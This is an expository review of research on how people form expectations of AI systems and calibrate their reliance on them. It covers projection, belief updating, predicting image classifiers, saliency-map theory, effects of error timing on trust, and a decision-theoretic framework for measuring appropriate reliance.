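Vafa and colleagues prove that a model that answers more questions correctly can perform worse once people choose what to use it for. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people consider easier. Users may correctly limit the first model to arithmetic but trust the second with all three subjects, including single-variable calculus.

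With ten questions of each kind and the payoffs from the Marvin game, the first model would yield 40 cents (10 × 4). The second would be right on 20 questions and wrong on 10, for a net loss of 80 cents (80 − 160 = −80).

To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored how well people's expectations matched eight models' answers. They used BERT to estimate the expectations. For each question, the score before rescaling is

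t × b + α(1 − t)(1 − b)

where t is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't, and b is the believed chance of a correct answer. The number α is the cost of a wrong answer relative to the gain from a right one. A user with these costs should use the model when b is at least α/(1 + α). In the Marvin game, α is 16/4 = 4, which gives the threshold of 80% again.

The table shows the rescaled scores for three of the models, where higher is better.

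| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 95% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

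The reversal is small, though. At the 99% threshold, the score is close to the average of 1 − b over the questions the model got wrong. Scores of 0.379 and 0.392 therefore mean that people gave both GPT-4 and Alpaca, on average, a little over a 60% chance of being right on questions the model got wrong. People could not foresee the mistakes of any of the models, which matters more than how the models rank. All eight models are now out of date, so the scores are mainly useful as evidence about people.

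The participants had also seen only one answer, while Marvin's users saw dozens. Vafa and colleagues suggest studying what people infer from several answers, and whether their inferences change as they become more familiar with language models.

### Using human difficulty as a guide

People may form these misplaced expectations because they assume that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection. They tested it with 414 school mathematics problems, on which ChatGPT 3.5 was right 82% of the time and people 67%. A problem's difficulty for people was unrelated to whether ChatGPT solved it.

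Participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people find hard. The effect was about half as strong as when they predicted a person's performance. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one, and gained more when it solved a hard problem.

Another of their experiments resembles the Marvin game. Participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a human or to the AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. Colours marked two types of problem.

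| Problem type | Human success | AI success |
|---|---|---|
| Blue (easy for people) | 78% | 66% |
| Green (hard for people) | 23% | 66% |

At the end, participants chose a human or the AI for ten more problems of each type. The best policy was to use the human for blue problems and the AI for green ones. When the AI had a name and a human-like manner, 55% of participants chose this policy, and 34% used the AI for everything. When the researchers presented the AI as a "black box", 73% chose the best policy and 15% used the AI for everything.

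Many participants did not act on the pattern, even though it had only one feature and the colours made it obvious. This is consistent with the finding that people struggle when errors occur on both sides of the boundary. But participants also had little reason to be careful, because using the AI for all 20 final problems would produce 13.2 successes on average, compared with 14.4 for the best policy.

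Projection also affected people's interest in a real product, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Current and expectant parents saw examples of its mistakes, all equally useless. Of those who saw mistakes that a person might reasonably make, 49% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw stranger mistakes.

### A conflicting result

If people assume that tasks hard for humans are also hard for AI, errors on easy tasks should discourage them more than errors on hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues tested this with 577 US adults and an AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions (*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, 2026).

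Each participant watched the tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a series of new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The bidding rules gave them an incentive to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents when the tool got easy diagrams wrong and 25 cents when it got hard ones wrong, a difference that was not statistically significant.

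Anthis and colleagues suggest that alignment (how well the tool's pattern of success matches what the user expected) and clarity (how sure the user is about what the tool can do) affect reliance. Errors on easy diagrams conflict with expectations, but participants could see the pattern because the diagrams appeared in order of difficulty. People may accept a strange pattern of errors if they can predict it. This would fit the Marvin game, where workers learned arbitrary conditions when the errors were regular enough.

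The experiment doesn't test that explanation, since the researchers did not vary how easy the pattern was to notice. They propose varying this next. Average bids also can't show whether participants learned the pattern, because someone who learned that the tool fails on easy diagrams should bid less on those and more on hard ones, and the two changes could cancel out.

The result also doesn't rule out projection. Participants' general expectations of how useful AI would be to them fell more after errors on easy diagrams. Among people who rarely read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five errors bid less if the errors were on easy diagrams. The researchers found this in an exploratory analysis, so it needs a separate test. The study could also have missed a small effect, because the researchers chose a sample size to detect differences of about 5 cents.

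### Slow updating and spillover between tasks

People may also revise their beliefs too slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI system to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. The system had a different fixed accuracy on each task, and each participant made 30 decisions about whether to accept its output.

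Their estimates of its accuracy moved in the direction Bayes's rule requires, but only about half as far. If the loan officer in the earlier example updated this way, one error would lower the believed chance of a right answer from 81.5% to about 70%, whereas Bayes's rule would lower it to 58.5%. Slow updating partly protects against a misleading run of results, but the officer then has to see more errors before recognising a real weakness.

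Participants also carried beliefs from one task to the next. When their estimate at the end of a task was 10 points higher, they began the next task 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues expected rational users to start afresh with each task. That standard seems too strict, since good results on one task are often some evidence of general quality. The carry-over is a problem when the system's accuracy on one task has little to do with its accuracy on another.

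*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't, and never formed a full picture of its strengths and weaknesses. This is less encouraging than the Marvin game, where the average worker came close to the ideal player. But workers in that game could earn money only by finding Marvin's weak spot, while most users of a classifier have other things to think about.

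An officer who makes the same assumption about the bank's classifier will see its good results on salaried applicants as a reason to trust it on self-employed ones. Salaried applicants outnumber the self-employed two to one, so most of the cases the officer sees will reinforce the mistake.

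## How people judge and predict image classifiers

Most people can tell a dog from a cat without training, so researchers can use image classifiers to compare what people see in a picture with how they expect a classifier to label it. In a prediction study, participants look at an image and predict the classifier's answer, which tests their mental model on one input. In a rating study, they watch the classifier at work and then fill in a questionnaire about how much they trust the system as a whole.

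### Predicting a baseball classifier

Bos, Glasgow and colleagues (2019) asked people to predict an image classifier's answers over several rounds and found that the predictions did not improve. Participants also tended to assume that the classifier processed images much as they did. In a follow-up, *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) tested whether extra information would help.

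Their 149 participants saw 60 photographs in three blocks of 20. Half the photographs showed baseball and the rest showed something else, usually another sport. For each photograph, participants gave their own label, predicted the classifier's label and rated their confidence in the prediction. They were then shown the classifier's label. The classifier was right on over 90% of its full collection, but the researchers chose photographs so that it was right on only 14 of the 20 in each block. The six errors in each block were three false positives (it labelled another subject as baseball) and three false negatives (it missed baseball).

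From the second block on, one group also saw each photograph's four "nearest neighbours". The classifier's neural network represents each photograph as 4,096 numbers. The researchers compressed these to two coordinates and selected the four photographs closest to the one being judged. The table gives the average number of correct predictions out of 20.

| Group | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
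| Photograph only | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Neighbours from block 2 on | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |

Always predicting that the classifier would be right would have scored 14. The group without neighbours never reached that score, despite feedback after every photograph. Its score of 12 in the first block matches the expected score from marking five photographs at random as errors, since on average 1.5 of those guesses would be right and 3.5 wrong (14 + 1.5 − 3.5 = 12). These participants seem to have known that the classifier made mistakes, but not on which photographs.

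The neighbours clearly helped, but only enough to beat the simple rule by 0.3 photographs in the last block. Workers in the Marvin game learned much more from feedback. The objects in that game had a few visible features and the errors usually followed a short rule, whereas nobody could state one for the baseball classifier.

The neighbours also sometimes misled participants, who treated them as evidence but couldn't tell when to ignore them. Participants gained most on photographs where the neighbours belonged to the category that the classifier chose, and did worse than the other group on photographs where few did.

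### What participants thought mattered

Participants wrote about 8,000 comments on their predictions. Glasgow and colleagues analysed a selection, mainly from people who did especially well or badly at predicting when the classifier would disagree with them. The comments mentioned players, equipment, the field, poses, blurriness and whether the photograph felt like baseball. One successful participant first thought that bats and gloves mattered most, but later decided that the field and uniforms did. A less successful participant reported that nothing had changed except how confused they were.

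People who saw neighbours wrote more about the classifier and less about equipment and uniforms. Seeing several photographs together may have encouraged them to look for a pattern across images. Comments like these show which explanations people can put into words, but people may predict well for reasons they cannot describe.

Seeing the neighbours unexpectedly made participants' own labels less accurate. People who saw only the photographs labelled about 98% correctly throughout. The other group labelled 98.9% correctly in the first block, then 92.4% and 93.4% once the neighbours appeared. On one photograph, 56% of this second group chose the right label, compared with 99% of the group without neighbours. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that people may "mechanomorphize" themselves, or start to see as the machine does.

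A person who checks a classifier is useful because they make different mistakes from it. An explanation that draws them towards the classifier's view makes them less likely to catch its errors.

### Expecting a classifier to see as people do

In *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI*, Mueller (2020) uses the title term for the assumption that an AI system's intelligence works like a human's. This assumption is common but often wrong for image classifiers. People can recognise an object in a line drawing, at an odd angle or against an unusual background because they infer its three-dimensional shape, but any of these changes can make a classifier misidentify it.

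People and classifiers also use different categories. People usually call a dog a dog, but a widely used set of 1,000 training categories has more than 100 breeds and no plain "dog". A classifier trained on it will label an unfamiliar dog as some breed. Mueller points out that an answer as specific as "Chesapeake Bay Retriever" suggests a precision that the system doesn't have.

Bos and colleagues viewed this habit more favourably, calling it "effective anthropomorphism" because comparing the classifier to oneself can be a good way to start forming a mental model. The baseball results partly support them. Participants labelled nearly every photograph correctly, so anyone who predicted that the classifier would always agree with them would have scored close to 14. Most participants without neighbours did worse because they expected the classifier to disagree with them on the wrong photographs.

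People seem to use a similar shortcut with generative AI, predicting its choices from their own. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) compared how strongly people's own choices were linked to the choices they expected from an AI system and from other people. Averaged over the decision problems, the link was 87% as strong for AI as for people. However, this shortcut works better on those who are in fact similar, and participants predicted other people's choices much more accurately than the AI's.

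### A formal theory of projection

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier's answer. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposed a formula for how people interpret these maps. In this theory, people first expect the classifier to choose the label they would choose. They then compare the map with the regions they would point to as the reason for each label, and shift their belief towards the label whose regions best match the map.

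For an image x, a label c and a saliency map e, the person's belief that the classifier chose c is

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) P(c′ | x)

where the sum runs over all the possible labels c′. P(c | x) is the belief before seeing the map. The term p(e | c, x) measures how likely the person would be to give this map as their own explanation for choosing c. This is Bayes's rule again, but the person is uncertain about a single answer, whereas Zahedi and colleagues' users are uncertain about what kind of system they have.

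The theory sets

p(e | c, x) = λ exp[−λ(1 − s)]

where s is the similarity between the classifier's map and the region the person would mark for c, and λ controls how quickly the value falls as the two become less alike. The exponential comes from a law proposed by the psychologist Roger Shepard, which describes how people generalise less from one thing to another as the two become less similar. The similarity is

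s = Σ eᵢdᵢ / (√Σ eᵢ² × √Σ dᵢ²)

where eᵢ and dᵢ are the strengths of pixel i in the classifier's map and in the person's own. It is 0 if the highlighted regions don't overlap and 1 if the two patterns are the same.

Suppose a photograph shows a cat on a keyboard, and a person thinks there is an 80% chance that the classifier chose "cat" and a 20% chance that it chose "keyboard". The map highlights the keys. Its similarity to the region the person would mark is 0.2 for "cat" and 0.7 for "keyboard". With λ = 4, the map is exp(4 × 0.5), or about 7.4, times as likely if the classifier chose "keyboard" as if it chose "cat". The person's belief in "keyboard" should rise from 20% to about 65%.

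If the person would mark the same region for both labels, the two similarities are equal and cancel out, so even a strange-looking map has no effect on the prediction.

### Testing the theory

Yang and colleagues used 89 photographs and a standard image classifier that was right on 30 of them and wrong on 59. Participants guessed which of two labels the classifier had given. One was the true label, and the other was the classifier's wrong answer or, if it had been right, a label it easily confused with the true one.

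A group of 41 people made predictions without saliency maps, and these predictions supplied the starting beliefs P(c | x). Another group of 46 saw the maps. A further 137 people marked the regions they thought were important for one of the two labels. The researchers averaged these markings, so λ was the only parameter they had to fit.

The table shows how often predictions matched the classifier's answer. The first two rows follow from the researchers' regression, and the last row is their average, weighted by the number of photographs.

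| Photographs | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier wrong (59) | 33% | 47% |
| Classifier right (30) | 86% | 83% |
| All (89) | 51% | 59% |

The maps helped people recognise the classifier's errors but slightly reduced their accuracy when it was right. The maps made predictions worse on 33 of the 89 photographs. Even with maps, participants did worse than if they had always chosen the false label, which would have matched the classifier 66% of the time. However, they had no reason to suspect that most of its answers were wrong.

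Without maps, participants expected the classifier to choose the true label 73% of the time. This fits the theory, because people find these photographs easy, but it would also fit a general belief that AI is accurate. The two explanations make different predictions only when people know the right label but would have missed it themselves, such as when someone has pointed out a camouflaged animal to them. If people project their own perception onto the classifier, they should expect it to miss the animal too.

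The formula's predictions of how well people would do on each photograph had a correlation of 0.86 with the real results, but the formula starts from beliefs measured on the same photographs, which may account for much of the agreement. The full formula also predicted responses to new photographs significantly better than a version that used only the starting beliefs. This is better evidence, and the comparison between maps therefore seems to explain some of what people do. The full formula also did better than a version that measured similarity by simple differences between pixels.

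The theory describes the average response of a group, and applying it to new images requires people to mark regions on each one. It also treats every image separately. Someone who has just seen ten maps that highlight the background will probably expect the next one to do the same, but the formula does not represent this learning. The theory can therefore explain how a person interprets one answer, but not how they learn an error boundary.

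### When the explanation and the classifier disagree

*AtomEx* (2026) shows how closely people may follow an explanation. It explains an image classifier with a scorecard of whole-number points. Participants predicted whether classifiers for beagles, school buses and prairie chickens would answer yes or no to 24 photographs, split equally between the two answers.

Participants' predictions matched the classifiers 60.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were most accurate on photographs of the target category, at 79.3%. On three photographs, the scorecard pointed to yes but the classifier's answer was no. Most participants followed the scorecard, so only 30% of predictions for these photographs were correct.

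The result rests on only three photographs, but it is consistent with the baseball study's finding about misleading neighbours. Participants were learning to predict the explanation, which only approximated the classifier. Such an explanation may be most harmful in unusual cases, which are also where users most need one.

### The wolf and the husky

In the best-known experiment on explanations and trust, from *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier learned to predict "wolf" when there was snow or a light background, and "husky" otherwise.

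The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were correct. In the other two, the classifier labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. They then saw the same photographs with explanations that highlighted the areas that most influenced each prediction, and answered the same questions again.

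| Students, out of 27 | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 | 3 |
| Mentioned snow as a feature it might use | 12 | 25 |

The students' trust fell as their mental models improved, which is the right result for a bad classifier. However, the experiment had no good classifier for comparison, so it cannot show whether explanations help people tell good classifiers from bad ones or just make them more suspicious. It also had no group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations. The students already knew about machine learning. Snow is also easy to recognise and name, but many real classifiers make errors for reasons that are harder to see on a map.

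The result also shows how a judgement of the whole system can differ from a prediction for one photograph. A student might mark the animal's face as the reason for either label. A map that highlighted only snow would then leave the student's prediction for that photograph unchanged under Yang and colleagues' formula, but it would still be a good reason not to trust the classifier on the next husky in snow.

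### One error at different times

Rating studies can vary what people see and measure how their trust changes. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) gave 364 people a simulated classifier that made at most one mistake in 14 images.

Any mistake the classifier made was a false positive, meaning it flagged something harmless as dangerous. Some participants imagined being military operators looking for threats, and others acted as social media moderators protecting teenagers from harmful content. The mistake was either severe or minor, based on what 117 other people had judged in advance. It came first, last, at a random point or not at all. The two settings, two levels of severity and four timings made 16 conditions.

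For each image, participants said whether they agreed with the classifier and then learned the correct answer. At the end, they rated their trust from 1 to 5. The table combines the two settings.

| Severity | Error first | Error last | Error at random | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Minor | 3.24 | 3.30 | 3.27 | 3.26 |

A minor error made little difference to trust, whenever it occurred. Trust was lowest when a severe error came last. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Another, who had seen the error first, initially thought the tool was bad but changed their mind as the correct answers accumulated.

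Freel and colleagues conclude that the effect of an error's timing depends on its severity, and their main analysis found a significant interaction (p = 0.005). That analysis included the participants who saw no error, whose scores of 3.40 and 3.26 should differ only by chance or because of the other images. Without these participants, severity and timing each remained significant, but the interaction did not (p = 0.08). The evidence that late errors are especially damaging when they are severe is therefore only suggestive.

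The evidence for a difference between the settings is weaker still. In the military setting, trust was 0.74 to 0.91 points lower after a late severe error than in five other conditions. None of the five included an early severe error, so these comparisons do not establish that a severe error lowers trust more at the end than at the start. In the social media setting, trust was 0.55 points lower with a late severe error than with no error, but this difference was not significant. The effect may still be the same size in both settings, and the analysis found no significant difference between them in the effects of timing and severity.

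The direction of the timing effect also conflicts with the evidence collected by Schlicker and colleagues, in which early errors did more harm. The timing of the ratings may matter, because participants in this study who saw the error last rated the classifier almost immediately afterwards, while those who saw it first watched 13 correct answers before rating it. A rating taken a day later might have shown a smaller difference.

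Every classifier that made an error was right on 13 of 14 images, so neither the timing nor the severity of the error should have mattered if trust were only an estimate of accuracy. But severity can reasonably affect a decision to use the system, because a classifier that mistakes something harmless for a serious threat may cause more damage than one that makes trivial mistakes at the same rate.

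The ratings can't separate these possibilities. The questionnaire covered whether the classifier was competent, risky to use, likely to act in the participant's best interest and reliable enough to depend on. A severe error might have made the classifier seem riskier without changing how often participants expected it to be right.

Freel and colleagues warn that designers could exploit the effect of timing by ending a session with correct answers, which would raise trust without making the classifier more accurate. They did not test such a design. Designers usually cannot know in advance which answers will be correct, but a system could show its highest-confidence answers last.

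### Errors on unfamiliar animals

The reason for a classifier's error may affect trust ratings less than the error's consequences. *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* (Harris, Capiola and colleagues, 2025), from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, describes a study of 130 people who supervised a classifier trained to recognise cats and dogs. In each of five rounds, participants saw 15 labelled images, five of them mislabelled, for 18 seconds. They corrected the labels and lost 25 cents for every image still mislabelled at the end.

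The classifier's errors were on cats and dogs in one group, and on animals it had never learned to recognise, such as squirrels, in the other. In both groups, a yellow border marked every error as a low-confidence answer. The researchers expected people to trust the classifier more, and correct it better, when it failed only on the unfamiliar animals.

| Measure | Errors on unfamiliar animals | Errors on cats and dogs | Significant? |
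|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of performance (1–5) | 3.38 | 3.14 | No |
| Rating of purpose (1–5) | 3.85 | 3.81 | No |
| Rating of how clear its workings are (1–5) | 3.18 | 2.85 | Yes |
| Intention to rely on it (1–7) | 3.60 | 3.51 | No |
| Errors corrected per round (out of 5) | 4.25 | 4.57 | Yes |
| Time to correct an error | 9.1 seconds | 9.6 seconds | Yes |

Participants who saw errors on unfamiliar animals thought they understood the classifier better, but they corrected fewer of its errors. Harris and colleagues suggest that participants became complacent because the pattern was so obvious, but acknowledge that the difference in corrections was small and may have been due to chance. The higher rating for clarity also needs caution, because it was the only one of four ratings to differ.

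Their written comments give better evidence of what they had learned. People in this group often explained that the classifier was good at cats and dogs and poor at anything else, which accurately describes the error boundary. The other group guessed that the errors depended on lighting, camera angle or breed. Ratings of performance and of intention to rely on the classifier barely reflected this difference in mental models.

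The study differs from Freel and colleagues' in several ways that could explain why trust changed so little. Mistaking a squirrel for a cat harms nobody, and the yellow borders showed participants in both groups where to look. Each participant also saw only one classifier, so they had nothing to compare it with.

### Where trust, judgement and behaviour diverge

In *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier*, Ingram, Moreton and colleagues (2021) had 74 participants work through 160 images with a classifier that was right half the time. Half of the images were clear, and the researchers cropped and blurred the rest. After the classifier labelled each image, participants rated how accurate the label was and how much they trusted the classifier, then kept the label or replaced it.

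| Classifier's answer | Accuracy rating | Trust rating | Labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, clear image | 92% | 72% | 87% |
| Right, unclear image | 59% | 51% | 60% |
| Wrong, unclear image | 34% | 36% | 31% |
| Wrong, clear image | 10% | 24% | 7% |

Participants were told to rate the accuracy of the current label and to base their trust rating on their whole experience so far. But the average trust rating was 48 points higher after a right answer on a clear image than after a wrong one, so trust ratings seem to have depended heavily on the answer participants had just seen. This may also explain why a late error did so much damage in Freel and colleagues' study.

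Participants' trust ratings were still less extreme than their behaviour. When a clear image had a wrong label, they reported 24% trust but kept only 7% of the labels. People who generally trusted machines more gave slightly higher trust ratings in these cases but were no more likely to keep the wrong label.

Ingram and colleagues also compared a plain screen with three that showed the classifier's confidence. Showing confidence did not significantly raise trust, although 93% of participants preferred one of those three screens. People's preference for an interface is therefore a poor guide to whether it changed their trust.

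In a prediction study, participants would instead have said which labels they expected before seeing them. Most prediction tasks involve no stakes beyond a small bonus, so good predictions show what a person believes but not whether they would trust the classifier. Conversely, two people who both rate their trust at 3 out of 5 may expect the classifier to fail on completely different images.

Even the decision to keep a label is hard to interpret when people can judge the image themselves. A participant who sees a clear photograph of a dog will keep the label "dog" whether or not they trust the classifier. The unclear images are more informative, because participants needed the classifier's help. On these, they kept 60% of the right labels and 31% of the wrong ones, but they lost nothing by being wrong. To find out how far people would depend on the classifier when it matters, researchers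 have to give them decisions that have real gains and losses and that they can't make just by looking at the image.

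## Measuring reliance against the best possible decisions

Even when decisions carry real gains and losses, researchers need a standard for judging them. Most judge by outcome, counting reliance on the classifier as appropriate if the answer the person followed proved correct. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that this standard leads to contradictions. They instead compare people's decisions with the best ones anyone could have made from the information available at the time.

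### Judging reliance by outcomes

*Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual outcome-based definition of appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found three ways of measuring it. Ten experiments counted how often people accepted wrong advice and rejected right advice. Another ten recorded each person's own answer first, then counted how often people switched to right advice and resisted wrong advice. The other two assessed whether the advice had improved or damaged the decision. All three methods sort decisions by whether the answers turned out to be correct.

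An invented example shows the contradiction. A classifier is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a person working alone is right on 50. With the classifier's help, the person accepts 60 of its 70 right answers and 28 of its 30 wrong ones, getting 62 cases right. By the usual definition, the person over-relied 28 times and under-relied 10 times, which makes over-reliance look like the main problem. But always following the classifier would have given the person 70 right answers, so relying on it more would have helped. Guo and colleagues point to published experiments with this pattern.

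They also object that the usual definition treats all mistakes alike. A loan officer who overrides a right answer makes a small misjudgement if that answer had a 55% chance of being right and a large one if it had a 95% chance, but the definition counts each as one case of under-reliance.

Their other objection is that the definition mixes two problems with different remedies. An officer may misjudge how often the classifier is right in general, which the bank could correct by publishing the classifier's accuracy. Or the officer may know the general figure but misjudge particular applicants, and so need better information about each case or a stronger reason to think about it.

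### A baseline and a benchmark

In Guo and colleagues' framework, a person makes their own prediction, sees the classifier's answer, and then chooses between the two. The main definitions are:

- **Reliance level (γ):** the share of disagreements in which the person's final decision is the classifier's answer. Agreements don't count, because they give no sign of which answer the person followed.
- **Rational baseline (R₀):** the expected score from using the same source every time, either the person's own predictions or the classifier's, whichever is better.
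- **Rational benchmark (R):** the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and picks the better one.
- **Appropriate reliance level:** the reliance level of that ideal decision-maker. A person over-relies if their own level is higher and under-relies if it is lower.

The difference R − R₀ is the most anyone could gain by choosing between the two answers case by case. A team that scores above R₀ achieves complementary performance.

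Guo and colleagues then divide a person's shortfall in two. Let B be the person's actual score, and let Rₘ be the best score possible for someone who follows the classifier exactly as often as this person does. Then

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the classifier too often or too rarely, while discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. A total loss of 1 means the person did no better than the baseline, and one above 1 means they did worse.

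### One hundred disagreements

Suppose the loan officer and the bank's classifier disagree about 100 applicants, of whom 50 are salaried and 50 self-employed. On a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right each time. The classifier is right about 45 of the salaried applicants and 15 of the self-employed. (The bank's classifier and officer would produce roughly these shares if they made their mistakes independently.)

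Always following the classifier gives 60 right decisions and never following it gives 40, so the baseline is 60. The best policy is to follow it only on salaried applicants. This gives 45 right decisions on them and 35 on the self-employed, so the benchmark is 80 and the appropriate reliance level is 50%.

| Disagreements in which the officer follows the classifier | Right decisions | Best possible at that reliance level | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
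|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 salaried applicants | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 chosen at random | 50 | 80 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 70 chosen at random | 54 | 72 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| All 100 | 60 | 60 | 1 | 0 |
| None | 40 | 40 | 2 | 0 |

The officer who follows the classifier on 50 randomly chosen applicants has exactly the right reliance level but makes 30 fewer correct decisions than the benchmark. All of this loss is discrimination loss, so a researcher who measured only how often the officer followed the classifier would not detect it.

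Outcome-based measures can also distinguish the first two officers. The best officer switches to the classifier's answer in 45 of the 60 cases where it is right (75%) and resists it in 35 of the 40 where it is wrong (87.5%). The random officer scores 50% on both. But a researcher who saw only the best officer's scores might conclude that the officer could improve, although nobody with the same information could do better.

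The fourth row shows a weakness in the decomposition. An officer who follows the classifier every time has no discrimination loss, even if they have no idea where it fails, because at 100% reliance there is only one possible set of cases on which to follow it. All the loss then appears as over-reliance. A trainer might therefore tell this officer to trust the classifier less. If the officer then followed it on 70 randomly chosen applicants, right decisions would fall from 60 to 54. Guo and colleagues accept that attempts to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

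Visser and colleagues argue a related point without the mathematics, that reducing trust makes people rely less on right answers as well as wrong ones, so they need reasons not to rely in particular cases. They suggest treating this wariness as distrust, on a separate scale from trust, so that a person could have high levels of both. An officer might then expect the classifier to be useful and still watch for cases where it could go wrong. They acknowledge that researchers have rarely tested this two-scale view.

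### Three experiments reconsidered

Guo and colleagues applied their framework to data from three published experiments. In the first, by Lai and Tan (2019), participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Lai and Tan measured trust by how often participants accepted the classifier's answers and found that trust and accuracy both rose as participants received more information from the classifier.

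Guo and colleagues reanalysed the five conditions in which participants saw the classifier's answers. Participants scored below the rational baseline in all five, so they would have done better by always following the classifier. The benchmark was only slightly above the baseline, because the classifier was so much better than the participants that their own judgements added little. The experiment was therefore poorly suited to studying complementary performance.

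Participants who were told the classifier's accuracy did better than those who saw a heatmap of the important words. The two groups had similar reliance loss, but the group told the accuracy had lower discrimination loss. This is surprising, because participants cannot tell from overall accuracy which reviews the classifier gets wrong. Knowing that the classifier was good may have led them to override it only when they felt very sure.

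The second experiment, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), used multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test and a system about as accurate as the participants. Teams did better than either the person or the system alone, but explanations did not significantly improve their results. The original researchers suspected that explanations had caused over-reliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed the system too often, but found that this hurt their results very little. Most of the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. Teams achieved only a small part of the possible gain over the baseline. Guo and colleagues recommend explanations that help people tell when the system is likely to be right and when it is likely to be wrong.

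In the third, by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the algorithm's prediction from the start, while others made their own prediction before seeing it and could then revise their answer. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. In the reanalysis, those who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have brought their overall reliance closer to the right level without helping them choose the right cases in which to rely on the algorithm.

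Participants in this experiment gave both a probability of re-arrest and a yes-or-no answer. Guo and colleagues conclude that people were better at giving probabilities, but the scoring rule makes it easier to score well that way. Both kinds of answer score 1 − (a − θ)², where a is the answer and θ is 1 if the defendant was re-arrested and 0 if not. Someone who knows nothing can answer 50% every time and score 0.75, but will average only 0.5 by guessing yes or no. Comparing participants' scores with and without the algorithm's help is more informative. The help improved their scores on probabilities but not on yes-or-no answers.

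### Estimating what was possible

The benchmark depends on how likely each answer was to be right, given everything visible at the time. Researchers can estimate this easily for two groups of 50 applicants, but it is harder for hotel reviews and legal questions because nearly every one is different. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate a range.

Their upper estimate assumes that an ideal decision-maker could have foreseen the recorded outcomes. For the lower estimate, they group similar cases and use the average result in each group, checking on held-out data that the groups are not too small. Their main results use the upper estimate, but they repeated the analysis with the lower one and reached the same conclusions.

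The second check matters because the upper estimate brings back the hindsight that the framework was meant to remove. If each of the 100 loan applicants were treated as unique, the upper estimate of the benchmark would be 100 right decisions instead of 80. The appropriate reliance level would then rise from 50% to 60%, and the best officer in the table would appear to under-rely.

The framework also limits people to two answers, their own or the classifier's. This works for yes-or-no questions, but someone estimating a number can settle on a value in between. Warranted trust requires that the classifier's performance caused the person's reliance, and the two losses don't measure whether it did.

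### From choices to beliefs

Like single choices, these losses do not show what a person believes. An officer who follows the classifier on all 100 applicants may think it is correct for 60% of them, with no way to tell which, or correct for 95% of every group.

Discrimination loss is also ambiguous because, as Guo and colleagues point out, a person may misjudge either the classifier's chance of being right or their own. An officer might know that the classifier is often wrong about the self-employed but wrongly believe that their own judgements of them are even less accurate.

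Researchers need a theory of how people turn beliefs into decisions, which would help explain why collaboration between people and AI so often disappoints. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, and so fell below the rational baseline. This average doesn't distinguish people who rarely followed good advice from people who followed advice in the wrong cases.

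In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) set out to explain why some studies find large gains from AI assistance and others find losses. They model trust as the weight a person gives to the classifier's evidence. This weight describes how people use advice, so it is closer to reliance than to the attitude that Lee and See call trust.

### Trust as a weight

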